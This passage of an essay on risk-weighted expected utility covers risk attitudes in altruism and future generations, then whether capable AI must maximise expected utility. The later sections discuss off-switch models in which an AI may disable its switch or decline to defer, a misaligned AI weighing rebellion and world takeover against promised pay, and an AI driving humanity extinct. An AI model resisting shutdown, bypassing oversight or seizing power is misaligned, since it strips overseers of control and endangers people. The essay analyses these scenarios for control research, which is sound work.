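Suppose Ann and Bob both have r(p) = p², and that the small benefit is worth 1 and the large one 10. Ann values the first policy at 1 and the second at 0.981. Bob values the first at 0.001 and the second at 0.0004. They have the preferences Allais described, and both prefer the first policy. Yet in each column the two policies produce the same benefits and differ only in who gets them, so an impartial policymaker should apparently be indifferent. If the first policy placed a burden on a third person, it would be hard to justify that burden to her.

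Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that attitudes to risk probably don't reflect people's best interests. Defenders can reply that impartiality applies to people's prospects, and that a policymaker needs to be indifferent between two policies only when they offer the same pattern of prospects. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh acknowledge this reply but find both kinds of impartiality plausible. The drawback of the reply is that it allows one policy to be better than another even though it is certain to turn out no better.

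In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) uses a case with the same structure against Pettigrew. We can calculate the REU of each person's prospects and add up the results, or we can add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and take the REU of the totals. The two methods agree for EU maximisers when the population is fixed and everyone uses the same probabilities. For other risk functions they can disagree, as they do for Ann and Bob. Pettigrew takes the totals first, so his rule permits the second policy, which both Ann and Bob oppose. Mogensen thinks a principle based on respect for people's attitudes to risk cannot permit this.

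Pettigrew had already pointed out that theories based on total good often override unanimous preferences. In his example, Ann is neutral about risk and Bob is mildly averse to it. The outcome depends on a coin flip, and both prefer an option that yields a total of 12 on heads and −8 on tails to one that yields 13 on heads and −7 on tails. The second option has the higher total either way, so it is better on any plausible theory based only on the total. In a later reply to Mogensen, Pettigrew added that we owe people a justification for the risk function we use, not for the resulting choice.

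Mogensen answers that this justification would be worth little to Ann and Bob, because the totals are equal under every risk function, including theirs. He also asks why a consequentialist, who thinks that only the goodness of outcomes matters, should defer to their attitudes to risk. His second point seems more damaging, because Pettigrew's argument is aimed at utilitarians. If many risk functions are rational, a utilitarian may use a cautious one, but only a further moral principle would require them to.

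### People whose existence depends on the choice

Choices about the far future also affect who will exist, and therefore which attitudes to risk there are to respect. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a parent deciding when to have a child. A child born now would have an even chance of a very happy life, worth 100, or a very unhappy one, worth −100, and would grow up cautious. A different child born later would certainly have a satisfactory life, worth 20, and would grow up to love risk. The cautious child, with r(p) = p², would value the gamble at −50 and so favour waiting. The risk-loving child, with r(p) = √p, would value it at about 41 and so favour not waiting. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk implies that the parent should have had the other.

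An obvious remedy, judging each option by the attitude of the person who would exist if we chose it, can favour an option that is worse however things turn out. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give the example of a parent choosing where to live, who would have a cautious child in the suburbs or a different, bold child in the city. Each child would face the same gamble as before, except that life in the suburbs is better by, say, 5 units whatever happens. The suburban child's prospects score −45 and the city child's score 41, so the remedy favours the city.

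When we know nothing about future people's attitudes to risk, Buchak's default is to apply one cautious risk function to whoever comes to exist, which favours waiting in the first case and the suburbs in the second. The puzzles return when we can predict the attitudes, because under her principle we must then use them. Pettigrew suggests that we should at least refuse a gamble if we would refuse it on behalf of every population that might exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this condition will often hold. The puzzles can arise even when every population is cautious, if some are more cautious than others.

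Mogensen's objection also applies to the default. If respect requires us to start from each person's own prospects, we need to know how good those prospects are. But someone who may never exist has no level of welfare in the outcomes where she is absent, so her REU is undefined. One could count only the people who are certain to exist, but that leaves out almost everyone in the far future. One could instead evaluate each person's prospects on the assumption that a particular population exists, add these up, and take the REU across the possible populations. Mogensen tests this with an example he credits to Timothy Luke Williamson, with three equally likely states, where everyone has r(p) = p².

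| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble G | Afryea 4, Csaba 0 | Afryea 10, Beom-seok 0, Csaba 0 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 10 |
| Gamble H | Afryea 4, Csaba 0 | Afryea 10, Beom-seok 0, Csaba 0 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 10, Csaba 1 |

Gambles G and H differ only in that Csaba exists in state 3 of H, with a life worth living. In G, each state has a different population, with total welfare of 4, 10 and 10, so the REU is 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67. In H, states 2 and 3 have the same population, so the method evaluates them together. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5, and Csaba has an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.25. These values add up to 5.25, compared with 10 for the same states in G, so the REU of H is only 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 = 4.56. The method ranks H below G because H contains an extra good life.

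Mogensen concludes that no known way of combining people's prospects both respects their attitudes and gives acceptable results when the population varies. Some philosophers would reply that not existing counts as zero welfare, which he finds incredible. That assumption ranks H above G, but it has a worse consequence. Suppose a couple will have one child, who has a 99% chance of a life worth 1 and a 1% chance of a life worth −1. The child could be any of many possible people, each very unlikely to exist. With r(p) = p², each possible person's small chance of a good life counts for almost nothing, while the much smaller chance of a bad one counts double. If there are 50 or more equally likely possible children, the sum is negative, which implies that the couple should remain childless.

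These objections allow an altruist to be cautious about the far future if her own risk function is risk-averse, but they greatly weaken the claim that respect for future people requires everyone to be cautious.

### Aversion to achieving nothing

Many donors who describe themselves as risk-averse prefer relieving poverty to reducing existential risk, or split their money between several charities, because they don't want their gift to be wasted. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the desire to make a difference* that this reasoning depends on donors' aversion to risk in the difference they themselves make. Aversion to the world going badly doesn't support it.

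The distinction explains why Buchak's steady programme looks like the cautious choice. Her existential insurance and her lottery ticket each have a 1% chance of making a difference of 100. If we apply r(p) = p² to the difference made, both score 0.01, while the steady programme scores about 0.9. A donor averse to achieving nothing therefore greatly prefers the steady programme, and is indifferent between the insurance, which might prevent a catastrophe, and the lottery ticket, which might bring about a triumph. A donor averse to bad outcomes for the world prefers the insurance.

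Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better. This kind of risk aversion can lead someone to choose an option that makes the world less likely to reach some levels of value and no more likely to reach any other. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this happens when a coin toss determines how good the world will be.

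| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Safe gift | 1 | 11 |
| Risky gift | 12 | 2 |

The risky gift gives the world an even chance of 2 or 12, which is better than the even chance of 1 or 11 that comes with the safe gift. But the safe gift always makes a difference of 1, while the risky gift makes a difference of 12 or −8. With r(p) = p², the risky gift's difference has a risk-weighted value of −3, compared with 1 for the safe gift, so a donor who is averse to risk in her own impact chooses the safe gift.

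When many people have such preferences, their choices can also combine to defeat everyone's purposes. Suppose a second donor has the same two options, except that her risky gift adds 12 on tails and takes away 8 on heads. If both donors make their risky gifts, the world is certain to be 4 units better than if they do nothing. But each prefers the safe gift, so together they improve the world by only 2 units.

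Greaves and colleagues consider whether wanting to make a difference might be justified as part of wanting a meaningful life, and they don't say that it is always wrong. But someone who makes the safe gift in this example can't defend it as what is best for other people. Donors who cite risk aversion as a reason to avoid long shots need to ask which kind of risk aversion they have.

### Background uncertainty and bundled risks

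Even an altruist who is averse to bad outcomes for the world may have less reason for caution than her risk function implies, because her gift is only a small influence on how the world goes. The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that when everything else is uncertain enough, the option with the higher expected utility can be better under every risk function.

Suppose a donor can secure 40 units of value for certain or take a coin flip for 100 or nothing. With r(p) = p², the flip is worth 25, so she takes the 40. Now suppose the value of the rest of the world is independent of her gift and follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, with a scale of 200 units. The chance that total value falls more than 200 units below the middle of that distribution is 15.1% if she takes the 40 and 14.8% if she takes the flip. The chance that it lands more than 200 units above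 the middle is 22.5% with the 40 and 24.4% with the flip. The flip also gives a better chance of reaching every other level, so it has the higher REU for any risk function that rises with probability.

The result requires the distribution of the rest of the world's value to have long tails. If it were a bell curve, the certain 40 would give slightly more protection against the very worst totals, and a sufficiently cautious altruist would still prefer it. The background uncertainty must also be large compared with the stakes. For a very unlikely prize with a much higher EU than the sure benefit, the scale of the Laplace distribution must be at least about the sure benefit divided by the probability of the prize. If a gift has a one-in-a-billion chance of making its difference, the scale must be at least about a billion times the sure benefit. Human extinction would itself change most of what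 the altruist is uncertain about, so the assumption of independence is much harder to defend for extinction risk than for an ordinary risky charity.

Considering many risks together can also make someone less cautious. Buchak compares a coin flip for $10 or nothing with a certain $4. For someone who values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p², the flip is worth only $2.50. But if she considers a series of these choices as a whole, the flips become the better option from eight rounds onwards, because the good and bad results tend to cancel out. Stefánsson applies this kind of reasoning to public policy in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*. A planner who considers a policy alongside the other risks that society will face should accept some policies that would be too risky in isolation. He argues that longtermists should include predicted future risks in this assessment, and that longtermism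 therefore supports more risk-taking by society.

This argument is convincing for research grants or local policy experiments, where one failure leaves the rest of the portfolio intact. It is much weaker for extinction, which would rule out any later gambles, and Buchak treats drastic climate change as a single gamble for a similar reason. An altruist therefore has good reason to take risks on most of her projects, but her view of the few that could determine humanity's future may still depend on her attitude to risk.

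## Must a capable AI agent maximise expected utility?

Many predictions about advanced AI assume that it will choose like an expected utility (EU) maximiser. The usual defence of this assumption is the coherence argument. An agent that does not maximise EU will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that does worse than some available alternative however things turn out. Very capable agents will not do that, because they would be needlessly giving up things they want. Very capable agents will therefore maximise EU, or at least choose as if they did.

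If the argument works, it applies to AI systems that nobody has built yet, whatever their design. Writers on AI risk often go on to infer that such systems will pursue goals persistently, acquire resources and resist shutdown. Those inferences also need a premise about the systems' preferences, since an agent could assign high utility to whatever it does and still count as an EU maximiser.

### Which axiom gives way

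The best-known recent objection to the coherence argument concerns completeness, the axiom that an agent must either prefer one of two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent has no preference between a teaching job and a job as a pilot, and still has none if the teaching job pays $100 less. It might swap the teaching job for the pilot's job, then swap that for the same teaching job at $100 less. But it can avoid this loss by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. This policy never requires it to act against a preference, because it has none between the pilot's job and the worse-paid teaching job.

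An agent that maximises REU can't defend itself this way. Its preferences are complete and transitive, and they have their own representation theorem. If its risk function has no jumps, it violates only one of the four axioms, independence. When it wants to depart from a plan, keeping to the plan means acting against a definite preference.

### Paying to avoid free information

Suppose an AI agent has r(p) = p² and, as in the earlier Allais example, utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1m and $5m. If the lottery draws any of tickets 12 to 100, the agent receives $1m whatever it does. For tickets 1 to 11, it can choose either $1m or a gamble that pays $5m on tickets 2 to 11 and nothing on ticket 1.

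If the agent chooses before the draw, it takes the certain million, which scores 1 against 0.9901 for the gamble. If it first learns that the winning ticket is one of the first eleven, the gamble offers a 10 in 11 chance of $5m, which has an REU of (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65. The million still scores 1, so the agent now prefers the gamble.

An agent that foresees this refuses to learn which group the ticket is in, even though the information is free. It values choosing without the information at 1, but learning the group would lead it to gamble, which it values in advance at 0.9901. An EU maximiser would have no such reason to refuse, because its preferences after learning the group would still agree with its earlier plan.

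If the agent can't avoid hearing the news, it will give up 0.005 units of utility to bind itself to taking the million, because that leaves it with 0.995, which is better than 0.9901. But it could have listened, taken the million anyway and had 1 for certain, so binding itself this way is a dominated strategy.

The loss can be larger than it is here. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent receives 1 outright or must choose between 1 and an even chance of 4.1 or nothing. If it faces the choice, it will gamble, because it values the gamble at 0.5² × 4.1 = 1.025. Before the toss, however, it values the plan to gamble at only 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3.1 = 0.756, compared with 1 if it declines, so it would give up as much as 0.24 to prevent itself from gambling.

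### Ignoring, foreseeing or keeping to a plan

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses examples with this structure to argue that rationality requires independence. He also gives one that works directly on the Allais preferences, without assuming anything about what the agent prefers after learning about the tickets. Here it is with the same figures. A fair coin decides which lottery the agent holds. On heads the agent has an 11% chance of $1m, and on tails it has the risky option from Allais's first choice. After the toss, someone offers to replace whichever lottery the agent holds with the one most people prefer to it, for a fee of 0.005.

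The agent accepts in both cases, because 0.015 is more than 0.0121 and 0.995 is more than 0.9901. But before the toss, it has a 45% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $1m and a 5% chance of $5m with or without the swaps, so the fee doesn't improve its overall chances. Suppose the agent can also pay 0.002 before the toss to cancel the offers.

| Treatment of future choices | What the agent does | REU before the toss |
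|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | Plans to refuse the offers, then pays 0.005 | 0.300 |
| Foresees them | Pays 0.002 to cancel the offers | 0.303 |
| Keeps to its plan | Refuses the offers and pays nothing | 0.305 |

Foresight reduces the loss, but only keeping to the plan removes it. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent can't avoid the loss this way, because its choice should depend only on the options still available. In the first example, an agent that learns the ticket is one of the first eleven and still takes the million is choosing what it now likes less. If it changed its preferences when it made the plan, the original preferences were the problem. If it made itself unable to deviate, it used an option that the example didn't include and that might have required giving something up. And if it values keeping to plans for its own sake, it is giving weight to a past decision whose reasons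 no longer apply.

Buchak can reply that the guarantee of $1m mattered as a feature of the whole gamble. Listening to the news brings a 1% chance of ending up with nothing, and a risk-avoidant agent may reasonably pay to avoid that chance. But only the agent's own later preference puts the guarantee at risk. Gustafsson makes this point about agents with cyclic preferences, and it applies here too. Still, the example shows a conflict between the agent's preferences at two times, so it counts against the rationality of REU only if a rational agent's preferences must agree across those times, which Buchak can deny.

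### Would a capable AI avoid these losses?

The coherence argument is meant to predict how AI agents will behave, so showing that an agent is irrational isn't enough to support it. An AI agent that keeps to its plans may be irrational by Gustafsson's standard and still never lose anything. If it chooses the plan with the highest REU at the start and carries it out, it will not follow a dominated strategy, because REU always ranks a plan below another that does better in every case. It will still show the Allais preferences when it faces either of Allais's choices on its own. Avoiding dominated strategies therefore doesn't require maximising EU.

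The same agent would gain nothing in the ticket example by turning itself into an EU maximiser. With r(p) = p, its successor would value the gamble at 1.82 after hearing the news and would take it. The original agent values that prospect at 0.9901 and was trying to avoid it. If it could redesign itself, it would do better to keep its risk function and become able to stick to plans.

Competition also seems unlikely to remove the weakness from an agent that does pay. The agent loses only when someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and can arrange the right sequence of choices. That person could often gain more by lying to the agent or by knowing the market better, and EU maximisation does not protect against either. Companies survive in competitive markets even though their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Exact EU maximisation is computationally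 intractable for an agent with a detailed picture of the world. The pressure towards EU should be strongest where exploitable choices are frequent and can cause large losses, as in automated trading, and much weaker elsewhere.

### Refusing information and deferring to people

One proposal for keeping AI under human control relies on the value of information. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act, switch itself off, or wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot is uncertain how good its action would be for the human, and the human's decision provides evidence. This gives the robot a reason to wait, but a weaker one if the human makes mistakes. In a later version, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot never disables its switch when the human is fully rational. When the human is only partly rational, the robot leaves the switch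 enabled only if it is uncertain about the human's utilities.

A risk-avoidant robot also waits if the human knows exactly how good the action is. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting then yields 10 or 0, which is at least as good as the alternatives in both cases. With r(p) = p², waiting scores 2.5 and acting scores −5.

The result can fail when the human learns only part of the truth. In the ticket example, suppose the robot can either take the million now or leave the decision to a person who will learn whether the ticket is one of the first eleven. The person has the same utilities as the robot but maximises EU, and so will gamble if the ticket is one of them. The robot values waiting at 0.9901 and acting at once at 1, so it doesn't wait. An EU-maximising robot would value waiting at 1.09, so it would wait. A designer who relies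 on uncertainty to make an AI defer must also consider the AI's attitude to risk, and whether the people it defers to share that attitude.

### Making AI cautious about resources

Some researchers want to make AI systems risk-averse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training them so that money, computing power and other resources have diminishing marginal utility. A misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend, would then prefer a high chance of a modest payment to a lower chance of taking over the world. The suggested utility function is u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and a larger α makes the AI more cautious.

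Suppose an AI with α = 0.01 could attempt a rebellion that has a 50% chance of winning it unlimited resources and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise, a promise of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. Forethought translates this into a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. An AI with α = 0.000001 would require a promise of about $3.94 million.

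Diminishing utility is the kind of risk aversion that EU theory permits, and it works very differently from a convex risk function. If utility rose in proportion to resources and r(p) = p², a rebellion with a 50% chance of success would be worth 0.5² = 0.25 of everything there is to win. A payment with a 51% chance of arriving would get a weight of 0.51² = 0.26, so people would have to promise the AI about 96% of everything to make rebellion the worse option. A risk-neutral AI would require 98%. The convex function hardly helps because it discounts both prospects by about the same factor, whereas diminishing utility limits how much the AI can gain from winning.

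Forethought also prefers its proposal to theories like Buchak's because the proposal satisfies all the axioms of EU, so an AI would have less reason to abandon it on reflection. The ticket example suggests that this advantage is smaller than it looks, since an REU maximiser has more reason to start keeping to its plans than to adopt EU. A stronger advantage seems to be that, with the proposed utility function, an AI's choices don't depend on how rich it already is or on unrelated risks, so trainers can tell which choice to reward without knowing either. An AI that rejects a gamble once will also reject any series of independent gambles of the same kind, whereas an REU maximiser may accept a long series of gambles that it would reject one at a time.

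Forethought acknowledges that the proposal has limits. It won't restrain an AI that is more confident of winning than of receiving its pay. The utility function is also bounded above but not below, so very bad outcomes count enormously. If such an AI cared only about human welfare, it might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a tiny risk of something worse. Pettigrew drew a similar conclusion from REU, but here it arises within EU. Forethought advises developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

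### Whose attitude should an AI agent use?

An AI that books travel or invests money for someone also needs an attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes two roles for such an AI. As a proxy, it represents its user and should take the risks the user would take. As an off-the-shelf tool, it has an attitude to risk that its developers set or tightly limit, and users choose between products, much as they choose a pension fund.

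The difference matters because most people are not risk-neutral. In experiments by Holt and Laury that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, between 56% and 81% of participants were averse to risk and 13% to 29% were neutral. But copying a cautious user's attitude to risk can be expensive. In one illustration, $10,000 invested in 1970 grew to about $390,000 by 2014 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one, although the aggressive portfolio's largest loss was 44%, compared with 14% for the conservative one.

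Clatterbuck and colleagues use the philosopher Johanna Thoma's classification of three views about taking risks for someone else. The agent may use any reasonable attitude to risk, must use a particular one, or must defer to the person it acts for. Buchak's default of being cautious when the person's attitude is unknown is an example of the second view. Clatterbuck and colleagues think deference suits proxies best, because an assistant that arranges meetings would misrepresent its user if its appetite for risk were very different from theirs. They find it less clear which view suits tools.

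Deference bears on the coherence argument because an AI that faithfully acts for a user with the Allais preferences, which most people have, would have to violate independence. It could still avoid paying to bind itself by agreeing on a plan with the user at the start and keeping to it.

### What language models do

Tests of whether current models obey the axioms have given mixed results, which Andrews (2026) reviews in *Revealed Rationality*. Tak and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the four axioms of EU and found widespread violations, though models that wrote more reasoning text did substantially better. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms, but Ajayi and colleagues (2026) later found substantial remaining incoherence, and Andrews considers Mazeika and colleagues' finding contested. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed that some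 inconsistencies are directly exploitable by constructing bets and trades that extract value from models.

Violations alone don't show that a model resembles Buchak's agent. A model that answers erratically will break independence, but it will also break transitivity, which REU preserves. To find an REU maximiser, a test would have to look for the Allais pattern and check that it persists when the question is reworded. Andrews warns that rewording a problem can change a model's answer, and cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving models specialist roles made their choices less consistent.

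High consistency scores can mislead in the other direction. In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a series of budgets to divide between two goods, in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. They measured consistency with an index that equals 1 when no budget has to shrink to remove contradictions between choices. The model averaged above 0.997 in every domain, higher than people in comparable experiments. But the index measures only whether some utility function over bundles of goods fits the choices. An REU maximiser would also score 1, because it ranks all bundles on a single scale.

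Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes using such tests to train models as well as evaluate them. His method generates artificial choice problems, collects a model's answers and calculates a penalty that falls to zero when the answers are consistent. It needs no human judgments about which answers are right. One test covers probabilities: if a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5, someone could bet against both and gain 0.05 per unit staked whatever the weather, so the penalty is 0.05. A second test uses budgets, as in the GPT-3.5 study. A third has the model divide money between assets that pay out in different circumstances, and checks whether all its choices maximise EU for a single set of probabilities and a single utility function with diminishing returns.

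An REU maximiser can pass the first two tests but can fail the third if given enough varied choices. Andrews found no study that applies the third test to language models. He notes that full EU also excludes ambiguity aversion, which some developers may want, and that weaker sets of axioms could allow it. A developer who trained a model against the third penalty would discourage Buchak's kind of caution along with genuine mistakes. If future systems do maximise EU, it may be because developers chose to train them that way.

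There is some evidence that training can change a model's attitude to risk. Forethought cites work by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained GPT-4o to choose cautiously between gambles using just 32 examples. In early experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2026), the caution models learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. But these models were responding to gambles they were offered, and a model with a real opportunity to seize power might choose differently.
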